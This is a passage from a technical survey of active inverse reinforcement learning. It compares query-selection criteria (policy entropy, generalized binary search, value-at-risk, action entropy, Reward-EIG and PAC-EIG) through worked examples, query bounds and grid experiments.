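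Ramachandran and Amir prove that, for $N$ states and a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs to reach an error of $\epsilon$ grows as $N^2 \log(1/\epsilon)$, provided that the size of every reward is at most of the order of $1/N$. They consider this limit harmless because dividing all rewards by a constant doesn't change the optimal policy. Lopes and colleagues object that this rescaling changes the likelihood and therefore the posterior. Without the limit, they estimate that the number of steps grows roughly as $M^6 e^{2M} \log(1/\epsilon)$ for a reward with $M$ parameters.

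Even within the limit, the bound has little practical use. If no reward exceeds $1/N$, $\eta$ is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the constant in the proof contains a factor of $e^{40}$, about $2 \times 10^{17}$. Ramachandran and Amir provide better evidence that the walk works with a test on a 16-state problem, where they found that the sampled rewards closely resembled the true distribution.

### Turning disagreement into a query

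Each sampled reward $R_i$ has its own Q-function, which the formula for a noisily rational expert turns into action probabilities $\pi_i(s,a)$. Lopes and colleagues look for disagreement between these probabilities instead of between the rewards, because uncertainty about the reward may not affect behaviour. In a state with only one available action, for example, the predicted choice is the same for every reward, so the expert's answer would provide no information.

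For each action in each state, $N$ sampled rewards give $N$ probabilities between 0 and 1. To measure how widely they spread, the algorithm divides this range into $K$ equal bins and records the fraction $\mu_{sa}(k)$ of the samples that fall into bin $k$. The bins are necessary because entropy is a less well-behaved measure of uncertainty for continuous quantities than for discrete ones. The mean entropy of a state is then

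$$\bar{H}(s) = -\frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu_{sa}(k)\,\log \mu_{sa}(k)$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The learner queries the state with the highest mean entropy.

In the three-block world, suppose half the samples are the stack reward and half the unstack reward, with $\eta = 1$ and ten bins. In the state where a sits on b and c lies on the floor, the expert moves c onto a with a probability of 50% under the stack reward and 9% under the unstack reward. The samples for this action fall equally into two bins, so its entropy is 1 bit. The probabilities are reversed for moving a to the floor, so its entropy is also 1 bit. Waiting and moving a onto c each have a probability of 20% under both rewards, so their entropy is 0. The mean entropy over these four actions is 0.5 bits.

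The criterion counts any disagreement about probabilities, even when all the samples agree on the best action. Later criteria address this weakness.

The complete algorithm repeatedly estimates the posterior by sampling, computes the mean entropy of every state, asks the expert what to do in the state with the highest mean entropy, and adds the answer to the demonstrations. Sampling takes most of the computing time. On a grid with 100 states, Lopes and colleagues needed about 12,000 samples, each of which required solving a decision process.

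They therefore propose a variant that needs less computation. It first finds the most probable reward by gradient ascent, then samples only rewards near it. To compute the gradient, it assumes that a small change in the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which is true except at rewards where two actions are tied. On the 100-state grid, this took about 50 gradient steps and 20 samples, which meant solving about 70 decision processes in total.

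The variant may miss useful queries when the posterior has several separate peaks. Suppose the goal could be in either of two distant cells. If the learner samples only around one of them, its samples will agree almost everywhere, and it may never query the states where the other goal would lead to a different action. Lopes and colleagues acknowledge that the variant may represent such a posterior poorly, and Ramachandran and Amir describe such posteriors as typical of inverse reinforcement learning.

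*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) later reduced the computation without restricting the search. Its algorithm, ValueWalk, reverses the order of the calculation by proposing a set of Q-values and working out the reward from the Bellman equation, much as RCSI does with its classifier's scores. The Q-values give the likelihood directly, and the reward is needed only to look up the prior, so the learner never has to plan for a proposed reward. Because equal volumes of Q-values don't correspond to equal volumes of rewards, the algorithm applies a correction factor. The calculation also yields gradients, which let the sampler take long steps towards plausible values instead of short random ones. Bajgar and colleagues report that ValueWalk scales better than PolicyWalk on problems with a finite number of states.

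### Searching for the top of a hill

Lopes and colleagues illustrate their algorithm with 21 states, the numbers from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Two actions move the agent one step to the left or right. The learner knows that the reward has the form

$$R(x) = \theta_1 (x - \theta_2)^2$$

but doesn't know $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$. The true reward is $-(x-0.15)^2$, a hill whose top lies between the states 0.1 and 0.2. The expert first demonstrates what to do in the three states at each end, and always moves inwards. This rules out a positive $\theta_1$, which would make the ends the best places to be, and puts the top of the hill somewhere between −0.8 and 0.8.

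With $\eta$ set to 500, the model predicts that the expert will almost always move towards the top. The probability of moving right from a given state is therefore close to 1 for samples whose top is further right and close to 0 for the others. If the sampled tops are spread evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, the best query is state 0, where they split equally and the entropy is 1 bit. The entropy falls to 0.81 bits at 0.4, where the split is three to one, and to 0.34 bits at 0.7, where it is fifteen to one.

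The table shows the queries in the run that Lopes and colleagues present, which used 400 sampled rewards per round.

| Queried state | Optimal action | Possible position of the top |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations | Inwards from both ends | −0.8 to 0.8 |
| 0 | Right | 0 to 0.8 |
| 0.3 | Left | 0 to 0.3 |
| 0.1 | Right | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 0.2 | Left | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The algorithm's queries roughly follow bisection, the standard method of repeatedly halving an interval until it is small enough. Exact bisection would have put the second query at 0.4 instead of 0.3, and the difference may come from the randomness of the samples. After four answers, the learner had identified the optimal action in all 21 states. A learner that queried the 15 undemonstrated states in random order would need about 11 queries on average to cover both 0.1 and 0.2.

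In a larger example, the puddle world, the agent must reach a goal in a continuous square while avoiding a puddle. The learner had to estimate the positions of both and the sizes of the reward and penalty. It queried ten states per round, choosing them around the goal and the puddle, where a small change in either position would alter the expert's route. Both examples are single runs, so they illustrate how the algorithm behaves but don't measure how much it reduces the need for expert input.

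### When choosing the state saves demonstrations

Lopes and colleagues measured the saving by comparing active queries with queries in randomly chosen states on two kinds of grid. They used the variant of the algorithm that needs less computation and averaged the results over 50 trials.

On a 15 × 15 grid, one unknown cell contained the goal and all other cells had a reward of 0. With active queries, the learner reached the same policy error using about a third as many samples as with random queries. It made ten queries at a time, so it could not use the first answers in a batch to choose the rest of the queries. Making one query at a time might have reduced the number of samples further, but would have taken more computation.

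On a 10 × 10 grid, each cell had its own independent reward between 0 and 1, and the learner made two queries at a time. Active queries brought no apparent advantage in this setup, and Lopes and colleagues conclude that any small benefit was not worth the extra computation.

Their explanation is that choosing which state to ask about helps only if the answer reveals something about other states. With a single goal, if the expert moves north from one cell, the learner can rule out every goal to the south, which settles the best action in many other cells. With an independent reward for every cell, the learner has no such rule to generalise from. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, support this with an earlier proof that any policy is optimal for some non-trivial reward. On a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, there are $4^{100}$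 policies that choose one action per cell, or about $10^{60}$. If all of them are possible, knowing the best action in 99 cells doesn't rule out any action in the last one, so the learner has to ask about every cell and the order hardly matters.

However, some policies are more probable than others, even though all are possible. Even if the rewards are independent, the expert's choices in two adjacent cells are not, because the expert may head for the same nearby high reward from both. The expert's answer in one cell should therefore change the probabilities of the possible answers in the other.

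More recent experiments suggest that this weaker connection can be useful. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) also compared grids with and without structure, asking the expert for a whole trajectory from each chosen state. On a 6 × 6 grid with only three unknown rewards, querying the state with the most uncertain Q-values was better than random at first, but later fell behind because it kept returning to states whose uncertainty no answer could reduce. On a 7 × 7 grid with an independent reward for every state, it had no advantage even at the start. Choosing queries by their expected information gain outperformed random querying on both grids.

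In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bajgar, Gould and colleagues tested the policy-entropy criterion on an 8 × 8 grid with independent rewards, asking the expert for one action at a time. The criterion led to higher regret than those based on information gain. The lack of advantage on the 10 × 10 grid may therefore be due partly to the criterion and partly to the missing structure.

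A designer can also put structure into the prior without reducing the number of parameters. Ramachandran and Amir did this for simulated adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon for treasure. Many neighbouring states in these games should have similar rewards. For example, once the agent has the treasure, it hardly matters whether a door is locked. An Ising prior, which links the rewards of neighbouring states, gave more accurate rewards than uniform or Gaussian priors. Lopes and colleagues expect active queries to help under such a prior, but they didn't test this.

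### Generalized binary search

The 21-state example worked because each answer eliminated about half of the remaining possibilities. Melo and Lopes turned this idea into an algorithm called *Generalized Binary Search for IRL* (GBS-IRL). They adapted a method that Nowak developed in 2011 for questions with two possible answers, and proved a bound on the number of queries. To their knowledge, no earlier active method for inverse reinforcement learning had such a bound.

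GBS-IRL starts with a finite set of rewards drawn from the prior. For each reward, it computes the optimal actions and stores them as a hypothesis, a table $h$ with $h(s,a) = 1$ if action $a$ is optimal in state $s$ and $-1$ if it isn't. If two rewards have the same table, the algorithm can discard one and add its probability to the other, so a reward and its potential-shaped versions count as one hypothesis.

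The model of the expert is also simpler than before. The expert takes the best action with probability $g$ and each other action with probability $b$, however bad it is, so the algorithm can't learn from a mistake how the inferior actions rank. After each answer, the algorithm multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by $\hat{g}$ if it predicted the expert's action and by $\hat{b}$ otherwise, where $\hat{g}$ and $\hat{b}$ are its estimates of $g$ and $b$. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With estimates of 0.75 and 0.25, each answer triples the odds of a hypothesis that predicted it against one that didn't.

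To choose a query, the algorithm computes how strongly the hypotheses agree in each state:

$$W(s) = \max_a \sum_h p(h)\,h(s,a)$$

If every hypothesis has one best action per state, $W(s)$ is twice the probability of the most likely best action, minus 1. If that probability is 90%, $W(s)$ is 0.8, and if it is 40%, $W(s)$ is −0.2. The algorithm normally queries the state with the lowest $W(s)$. With two actions, this is the state where the probability is split most evenly between them, as in bisection.

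The algorithm first groups states together if each hypothesis assigns the same action to all of them, and calls two groups neighbours if only one hypothesis assigns them different actions. The one exception is when two neighbouring groups both score above the minimum but have different leading actions. The hypothesis that distinguishes them must then be probable enough to change the leading action, so the algorithm tests it by querying one of the two groups at random.

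Melo and Lopes prove that GBS-IRL identifies the correct hypothesis with a probability above $1-\delta$ after $t$ queries if

$$t \geq \frac{1}{\lambda} \log \frac{|H|}{\delta}, \qquad \lambda = \min\left\{\frac{1-c^{*}}{2}, \frac{1}{4}\right\} \cdot \min_s\,(\hat{g}-\hat{b})\left(\frac{g}{\hat{g}} - \frac{b}{\hat{b}}\right)$$

where $|H|$ is the number of hypotheses and $g$, $b$ and their estimates may vary between states. The number $c^{*}$ measures how informative the available queries are, with lower values being better. It is below 1 as long as no hypothesis recommends the same actions everywhere. The bound requires four conditions:

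- The correct hypothesis is in the set.
- Every hypothesis has exactly one best action in each state.
- A chain of neighbouring groups connects any two groups of states.
- The learner overestimates how often the expert makes mistakes.

The 21 states satisfy the third condition if the top of the hill lies between a different pair of adjacent states under each hypothesis. For example, the recommended actions at 0.1 and 0.2 differ only under the hypothesis with its top between them, so the states form a chain from −1 to 1.

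For example, suppose there are two actions, the expert is right 90% of the time, the learner assumes 75%, and $c^{*}$ is at most 0.5. Then $\lambda$ is 0.1, and 93 queries are enough to identify the correct one of 500 hypotheses with 95% confidence. Ten times as many hypotheses would require only 23 more queries. If the expert never erred and each answer halved the remaining hypotheses, about nine queries would be enough, so most of the 93 guard against mistakes.

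The conditions exclude many problems. A reward space rich enough to produce every policy violates the third condition, which agrees with the result on the 10 × 10 grid. The blocks world violates the second, since six opening moves are equally good when three blocks lie on the floor. When states have several best actions, $c^{*}$ can easily reach 1, which makes $\lambda$ zero and the bound uninformative.

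For such cases, Melo and Lopes offer a version that tries to find only one good action in each state and stops when it is confident enough about its choice in every state. It treats all the optimal actions in a state as a single answer, so it eliminates wrong hypotheses more slowly. They also suggest asking whether a given action is optimal in a given state, which restores the stronger guarantee that holds for questions with two answers.

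### Tests with 500 candidate rewards

Melo and Lopes tested GBS-IRL with sets of 500 candidate rewards that always included the true one. The simulated expert was right 90% of the time. They ran 200 trials of 100 queries for each problem and compared the algorithm with two others from 2011. Imitation query-by-committee, by Judah and colleagues, uses the entropy of the candidates' votes for each action and closely resembles the 2009 criterion. Expected myopic gain, by Cohn and colleagues, estimates what the learner would gain from each possible answer.

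On random problems with 10 states, all three methods performed about equally well at first, and then GBS-IRL moved slightly ahead. Expected myopic gain took many times longer to compute, so Melo and Lopes dropped it from the larger tests. With 50 or 100 states, query-by-committee's performance dropped more than GBS-IRL's when the number of actions rose from five to ten, probably because query-by-committee measures disagreement over all the actions, while GBS-IRL needs to find only one good action per state.

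The two algorithms performed nearly equally on three structured problems with 400 to 16,875 states. In the largest, a driving task with five actions, GBS-IRL found the correct reward after about 10 queries. It needed about 20 in a maze with 900 states, possibly because the only reward was at the goal and many candidate rewards led to similar behaviour in most of the maze. Structure again mattered more than size, as both algorithms did better on these problems than on the random ones with 50 or 100 states.

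None of these tests compared the queries with randomly chosen states, so they don't show how many demonstrations the queries saved. They also don't test the bound, because the learner was given the expert's exact error rate, which makes $\lambda$ zero, and some states had several optimal actions. Above all, choosing from 500 rewards that include the right one is much easier than finding an unlisted reward. If the true reward were missing, the algorithm could assign high probability to a wrong one, as can happen with the goal-inference methods of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues.

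### Asking for rewards as well as actions

Some people can't demonstrate a task but can recognise success. Melo and Lopes give the example of a user who finds a maze hard to navigate but could still reward a robot for getting out. They therefore extend GBS-IRL to accept statements about a state's reward, allowing for some error. The algorithm first finds the state where it would normally ask for an action and groups the candidate rewards by which action each makes best there. It then looks for the state whose reward best separates these groups, and asks for that reward instead.

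Melo and Lopes tried the two kinds of feedback on a 19 × 10 grid with a goal in one corner. When the expert gave feedback on randomly chosen states, the learner improved with actions alone, rewards alone or a mixture. They conclude that actions are generally more informative than rewards, unless the reward is unusually revealing.

When the learner could ask only about rewards, the result depended heavily on how the reward was spread over the grid. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, learning was slow and active queries were only somewhat better than random ones, because almost every answer was 0 and ruled out only the candidates with a reward in the queried cell. After potential shaping, the reward of an ordinary cell also carried information about the goal, and the learner found the right reward extremely quickly even with random queries. Shaping can greatly change what answers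 about the reward reveal, although it doesn't affect what demonstrations reveal. However, the expert would need to put a number on the progress made at each step, which is harder than recognising the goal.

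## Choosing questions by risk and by information gained

The goal of learning may be an accurate estimate of the reward, for example to study what motivates a mouse in a maze, or it may only be a policy that acts well. With a fixed set of demonstrations, the two aims hardly differ, because a better estimate of the reward usually leads to a better policy. Bajgar and colleagues point out that the difference matters once the learner chooses its own queries. If one action in a state is already known to be worse than another, finding out how much worse has no practical use.

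Two road junctions show the difference. At the first, the main road's Q-value is higher than a muddy detour's by either 0.1 or 4, with equal probability. At the second, one of two lanes is better by 1, but the learner doesn't know which. The expert is noisily rational with $\eta = 1$, and an answer at one junction gives no information about the other.

At the first junction, the expert takes the main road 52% of the time if the gap is 0.1 and 98% of the time if it is 4. One answer gives an average of 0.24 bits of information about the reward. At the second junction, the expert takes the better lane 73% of the time, and one answer gives 0.16 bits. The first junction is therefore the better place to ask for learning the reward, but asking there doesn't improve the learner's driving, because it will take the main road whatever the answer. At the second junction, the learner can only guess, with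 an expected loss of 0.5, and copying the expert's answer reduces that loss to 0.27.

### Where policy entropy picks the wrong state

The policy-entropy criterion of Lopes and colleagues measures disagreement about the expert's action probabilities even when the best action is certain. Bajgar and colleagues show this drawback in an example with two states, two actions per state, and $\eta = 2$.

In state $s_1$, the first action has a reward of 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the second has a reward of 1. The first action is best either way. However, the two possible rewards imply two different probabilities for it, so the entropy is 1.0 bit. In state $s_0$, each action independently has a reward of 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. The two actions are equally good with probability 0.82, and each is the better one with probability 0.09. The entropy is

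$$-0.82 \log_2 0.82 - 2 \times 0.09 \log_2 0.09 = 0.860$$

The criterion therefore selects $s_1$, where the learner already knows what to do, over $s_0$, where it doesn't.

This calculation treats any two different probabilities as distinct, but the original algorithm groups probabilities into bins. In $s_1$ the expert takes the first action more than 99.9% of the time under both rewards. With ten bins, both probabilities fall into the top bin, so the entropy is 0 and the algorithm selects $s_0$. The problem returns with smaller rewards. For example, if the first action's reward in $s_1$ were 1.5 or 2, the expert would take it 73% or 88% of the time. These probabilities fall into different bins, so the entropy is again 1 bit.

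### Asking where the policy might lose most

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, base the choice on the apprentice policy's possible losses. They borrow value-at-risk from finance, where it denotes a loss that the actual outcome will exceed only with some small probability. For a state $s$ and an apprentice policy $\pi_A$, it is

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(s) = \min\{x : P(V^{*}_R(s) - V^{\pi_A}_R(s) \leq x \mid D) \geq \alpha\}$$

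The apprentice policy $\pi_A$ is the optimal policy for the most probable reward so far. The difference $V^{*}_R(s) - V^{\pi_A}_R(s)$ is the regret of starting in $s$ and following $\pi_A$ if the true reward is $R$. To estimate the value-at-risk of this regret, the algorithm samples rewards from the posterior, computes the regret under each and sorts the results. With 1,000 samples and $\alpha = 0.95$, it takes roughly the 950th smallest regret, or a slightly larger one to allow for sampling error. It then queries the state with the highest value-at-risk.

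The learner can stop asking for demonstrations once the value-at-risk of every state is below a threshold, because more demonstrations can't then improve the policy much. Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the regret by the value of optimal behaviour, so that a threshold of 5% means the policy very probably achieves at least 95% of the optimal value. This works only if the optimal values are positive, and the confidence is only as reliable as the prior and the model of the expert.

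In one example, a small grid, every route from the rightmost cells passes through blue cells. Policy entropy and value-at-risk began with the same query. Policy entropy then selected another cell beside a blue one, although the penalty for blue could not affect any decision there. Value-at-risk selected a cell beside a yellow one that the agent could avoid.

On 8 × 8 grids whose rewards depended on 48 random features, value-at-risk queries reduced regret faster than policy entropy or random queries. The advantage was largest when few states were informative. On a grid with barriers and sparse features, random querying needed about 3.45 times as many demonstrations as value-at-risk querying to bring the worst-case regret below 0.01. Brown and colleagues also simulated a robot learning where to put a vase or a spoon on a crowded table. The 0.95 value-at-risk stayed above the robot's largest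 placement error, and the gap narrowed as demonstrations accumulated. This result supports using value-at-risk as a stopping rule, at least when the expert fits the model.

Value-at-risk is a quantile of the loss, so it does not depend on how large the losses beyond that quantile are. If the apprentice's behaviour from a state is optimal under 96% of the sampled rewards, the 0.95 value-at-risk is 0, even if the behaviour is disastrous under the other 4%.

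Value-at-risk can also select the less useful query, because the regret from a state includes mistakes that the policy makes later. In a counterexample by Bajgar and colleagues, one action in the first state gives a reward of 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state. There, one action gives 10 and the other −10, and the episode ends. The learner knows the possible rewards but not which action gives which. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that is wrong both times loses 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 from the first state and 20 from the second, so the criterion selects the first. Bajgar and colleagues compare the optimum with the policy's average value, which halves both figures but keeps their order. Suppose that episodes start in either state equally often and that an answer reveals the better action. A query in the first state then reduces the expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas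 a query in the second reduces it to 1.

### The jail that traps action entropy

The criteria so far request one action at a time. Kweon, Hwang and Park (2023), in *Trajectory-Based Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Learning from Demonstration*, request a whole trajectory and choose only where it starts. Let $\bar\pi(a \mid s)$ be the expert's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, averaged over the posterior. Their criterion for a starting state $s_0$ is

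$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{s_t \in \tau} H\big(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory that the expert might produce from $s_0$, and $H$ is the entropy of the predicted action. The learner thus requests demonstrations from places where it finds the expert hard to predict.

An expert's actions can be hard to predict even when they would teach the learner nothing about the reward. Bajgar and colleagues show this with a 6 × 6 grid. The goal gives a reward of 100, ordinary cells give −1, and the learner has to infer the rewards for mud, water and lava. The bottom left corner is a "jail", which an agent can enter but never leave. All five actions have the same effect there, so the expert takes each with a probability of 20% under any reward. The entropy of the expert's action is therefore $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits, the maximum for five actions, and it stays that high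 at every later step.

The action-entropy rule therefore chose the jail as the starting state for every demonstration, and the learner learned nothing. In their earlier workshop paper, Bajgar and colleagues cut these demonstrations off after 15 steps because they would never have ended. When the learner asks for single actions instead of full demonstrations, any state that ends the episode causes a similar problem if the learner may query it, because no action there makes a difference.

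Splitting the entropy into two parts shows what goes wrong. For a single action and $M$ sampled rewards with action probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_M$,

$$H\big(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) = I(a; R \mid s) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The term $I(a;R \mid s)$ is the mutual information between the action and the reward, or how much seeing the action would reveal about the reward on average. The last term is the expert's randomness, which would remain even if the learner knew the reward exactly. In the jail, the mutual information is 0 and the expert's randomness is 2.32 bits.

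The workshop paper mistakenly attributes the same flaw to policy entropy. In the jail, the action probabilities are the same under every sampled reward, so policy entropy is 0.

### Information about the reward

Bajgar and colleagues' criterion for learning the reward, Reward-EIG, keeps only the useful part of the entropy. "EIG" stands for expected information gain. To score a starting state, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

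1. Draw $N$ rewards from the posterior and compute the noisily rational policy for each.
2. Simulate $K$ trajectories from the starting state with each policy.
3. For each simulated trajectory, compute its probability under the reward that produced it and its average probability under all the sampled rewards.
4. Average the logarithm of the ratio between the two.

In symbols, if $\tau_{ij}$ is the $j$-th trajectory simulated with reward $R_i$,

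$$\mathrm{EIG}(s_0) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big[\log p(\tau_{ij} \mid R_i, s_0) - \log p(\tau_{ij} \mid s_0)\big]$$

A high score means that different rewards would produce recognisably different demonstrations. In the jail, each trajectory has the same probability under every reward, so each ratio is 1 and the score is 0. The dynamics cancel, as they do in the posterior.

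In the workshop paper, Bajgar and colleagues used 20 rewards with two trajectories each. Because the average in step 3 includes the trajectory's own reward, no ratio can exceed 20. The estimate therefore cannot exceed $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits, even if a long demonstration would reveal more.

Simulating the same number of trajectories from every state wastes effort on obviously uninformative states. A second version of the algorithm starts with a few simulations from each state, then runs the rest from the states where the current estimate plus three standard deviations is highest. Equal allocation needed about twice as many simulations to match it.

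Information-gain criteria had previously been slow. When Brown and colleagues tested one on queries that ask a person to criticise a robot's behaviour, each iteration took about 866 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for value-at-risk. The information-gain method had to repeat Bayesian inference to evaluate its possible queries, whereas Reward-EIG reuses a single set of posterior samples for all of them. In Bajgar and colleagues' later experiments, scoring the states took less than 0.03 seconds per query with any criterion, while sampling the posterior took between 5 seconds and 5 minutes.

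### Information about the policy's mistakes

If the goal is only to act well, the ideal query is the one that most reduces the learner's expected regret. Finding it takes too much computation, because for every possible reward and every answer the expert might give, the learner would have to update the posterior, plan a new policy and evaluate it.

Maximising the information about the policy's total regret takes less computation, but it can miss an obvious question. Suppose the learner can choose a safe action worth 0 or one of two risky actions. One risky action is worth 50 and the other −100, but the learner doesn't know which is which. Each has an expected value of −25, so the learner chooses the safe action, and its regret is certain to be 50. Asking which risky action is better would show the learner how to gain 50, but the answer would give no information about the regret, which is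 already known.

PAC-EIG, Bajgar and colleagues' criterion for acting well, avoids this by comparing the apprentice's action with each alternative separately. The immediate regret relative to action $a$ is

$$\ell_R(s,a) = \max\{0,\; Q^{*}_R(s,a) - Q^{*}_R(s,\pi_A(s))\}$$

In the example, this is 50 for one risky action and 0 for the other, and the learner is uncertain which is which, so a query there scores well.

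"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". A policy meets this standard if its regret is below $\epsilon$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ under the current posterior. The learner sorts each immediate regret into three classes:

- correct, if it is 0
- approximately correct, if it is above 0 but no more than $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$
- not approximately correct, if it is above $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$

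The threshold contains the factor $1-\gamma$ because losses add up over the steps. A policy that loses at most $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ at each step has a total discounted loss of at most $\epsilon$.

The calculation resembles Reward-EIG's. The algorithm samples Q-functions from the posterior and, for each sample, works out a table that gives the class of every action in every state. It then simulates the expert's answers and averages the same kind of log-ratio, but it computes the first probability by averaging over all samples with the same table. Two rewards that agree on the classes therefore count as one, and evidence that could only distinguish between them adds nothing to the score.

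On a large grid, nearly every sample may have a different table. In that case PAC-EIG has nothing to average over and yields the same scores as Reward-EIG. Bajgar and colleagues suggest comparing the tables only for states on or near the simulated trajectory, since regrets in distant states have little influence on what the expert does along it.

The following table applies all five criteria to the two junctions and the jail, for queries about a single action with $\eta = 1$. Policy entropy uses ten bins.

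| Criterion | Known best road, unknown gap | Unknown best lane | Jail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Value-at-risk of regret (0.95) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Action entropy | 0.81 bits | 1 bit | 2.32 bits |
| Reward-EIG | 0.24 bits | 0.16 bits | 0 |
| PAC-EIG | 0 | 0.16 bits | 0 |

Only value-at-risk and PAC-EIG single out the lane as the question that would improve the apprentice's driving.

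### A bound on the number of queries

Bajgar and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected number of queries that PAC-EIG needs to produce a PAC policy. The proof has three steps:

1. If no policy meets the standard, the apprentice's regret is at least $\epsilon$ with a probability above $\delta$. A large total regret requires a large immediate regret somewhere. With $|S|$ states to share the blame, at least one has an immediate regret of $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ or more with a probability of at least $\delta/|S|$.
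2. The proof assumes an apprentice that chooses the action most likely to be optimal. Its action in that state is therefore optimal with a probability of at least $1/|A|$. A noisily rational expert would behave differently if another action were better by $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$, so the expert's answer must provide some minimum amount of information about which case holds.
3. The learner's initial uncertainty about the classes is finite. Since each query removes at least the minimum on average, dividing the initial uncertainty by the minimum gives the bound.

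In its latest form, the bound on the expected number of queries $n$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[n] \leq \frac{4h\,|A|^2(|A|-1)^3\,|S|}{\delta\left(1-e^{-\eta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)^2}, \qquad h = |S|\,|A|\,(|A|-1)\log 3$$

where $h$ is the largest possible initial uncertainty, and $\eta$ is the expert-rationality parameter that Bajgar and colleagues call $\beta$.

For a grid with 64 states and 4 actions, with $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, $\eta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound works out to about $2 \times 10^{12}$ queries. An expert who answered one per second would need about 75,000 years. In the experiments, tens of queries were often enough. The version that Bajgar and colleagues published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* gives about $1.5 \times 10^{11}$ with the same numbers. This bound is smaller partly because it counts the uncertainty for a single apprentice policy, although the policy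 can change after every answer.

The bound is so high because the proof assumes the worst at every step. In this example, the probability of a serious mistake in the state in question might be only 0.0016, and the better action might be better by only 0.01. The expert would then choose it only 2% more often than the apprentice's action. Each query is guaranteed to provide at least about $3.5 \times 10^{-10}$ natural units of information, out of an initial uncertainty of up to 844.

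This number isn't useful for planning a study, but the theorem shows that the learner can't get stuck as it does in the jail. As long as the policy falls short, some query is informative, and PAC-EIG will find one. Doubling the number of states quadruples the limit, halving $\delta$ doubles it, and halving a small $\epsilon$ roughly quadruples it.

The theorem doesn't show that PAC-EIG is better than asking at random. A random query reaches the informative state one time in 64, so the same proof gives random querying a limit 64 times as high. But both limits are so far above what happens in practice that comparing them reveals little.

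Bajgar and colleagues describe their theorem as the first such guarantee for imperfect experts. Melo and Lopes's earlier bound also allowed for mistakes, but it concerned finding the correct hypothesis in a finite list. The newer theorem limits regret and works with any prior over rewards on a finite set of states. But it assumes that the learner knows the expert's $\eta$, and its guarantee holds only under the learner's own posterior, so it does not limit the actual regret if the prior rules out the true reward.

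### Results on grids

Bajgar and colleagues compared the criteria on three kinds of grid, with 16 random instances of each. The simulated expert followed the noisily rational model, and the learner was given $\eta$. These are favourable conditions, and the results don't show how well the criteria would work for a person whose mistakes follow another pattern.

On the grid with the jail, each query requested a full trajectory. Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG both led to an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 instances.

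The second kind was the 8 × 8 grid with independent rewards on which policy entropy did worse than the information criteria. Episodes could start in any state. With queries about single actions, Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG also led to less uncertainty about the reward and lower regret than random queries and action entropy. Value-at-risk did about as well as they did. Action entropy improved little after about 50 queries because it kept returning to states where several actions were similarly good, so a milder form of the jail problem occurs even on ordinary grids.

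On this grid, the two information criteria did about equally well at both aims. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that learning about the reward and learning about regret are closely related when the agent can start in any state. The agent might be in any cell, so knowing any cell's reward is likely to be useful.

The third kind, a 10 × 10 grid with only two starting cells, separated the aims. An agent that starts in one of two places may never see much of the grid, and mistakes in cells it never enters cost it nothing. The expected number of visits to a state, with later visits discounted, is

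$$\nu(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, I(s_t = s)\right]$$

where $I$ is 1 if the agent is in $s$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The apprentice's total regret is exactly the sum of its immediate regrets, each multiplied by $\nu(s)$. Bajgar and colleagues therefore multiply the information about each state by the same weight.

With this weighting, PAC-EIG reached zero regret by the 50th query. By then, the posterior probability of a regret above 0.1 was also below 10%. Value-at-risk and Reward-EIG reduced uncertainty about the reward by similar amounts, but both led to higher regret. PAC-EIG without the weights did about as well as those two, so the improvement came from the weighting. However, the theorem covers only the unweighted version.

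Value-at-risk thus remains a reasonable choice when episodes can start anywhere. It needs no simulated answers, and its stopping rule is easy to interpret. Its main disadvantage on the third grid may have been that it scores every state as if an episode began there, even states the agent would rarely visit.

### Single actions or whole trajectories

A whole trajectory gives at least as much information as its first action, so the bound also holds for trajectory queries. Bajgar and colleagues could not prove a better bound without further assumptions, because an episode might end after one step.

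Their workshop paper compares queries for whole trajectories, which averaged 8.8 steps, with queries for single actions on the grid with the jail and on a 7 × 7 grid with random rewards. Whole trajectories were clearly more useful for the same number of queries, but separately chosen states were more useful for the same number of demonstrated actions. The learner can place each single-action query in a state where it is uncertain, whereas the expert's actions determine the path of a trajectory, which often passes through states whose best action the learner has already learned.

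On the grid with the jail, the disadvantage of single queries mostly disappeared, even with equal numbers of queries. Only a few starting cells were informative, and the expert's first action from one of them provided nearly all the information.

Kweon and colleagues rate a trajectory by adding up a score for each of its states. Adding up information gains this way can count the same information more than once, because neighbouring states often reveal the same thing about the reward and a trajectory may return to a state. Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG avoid this by using the probability of the trajectory as a whole.

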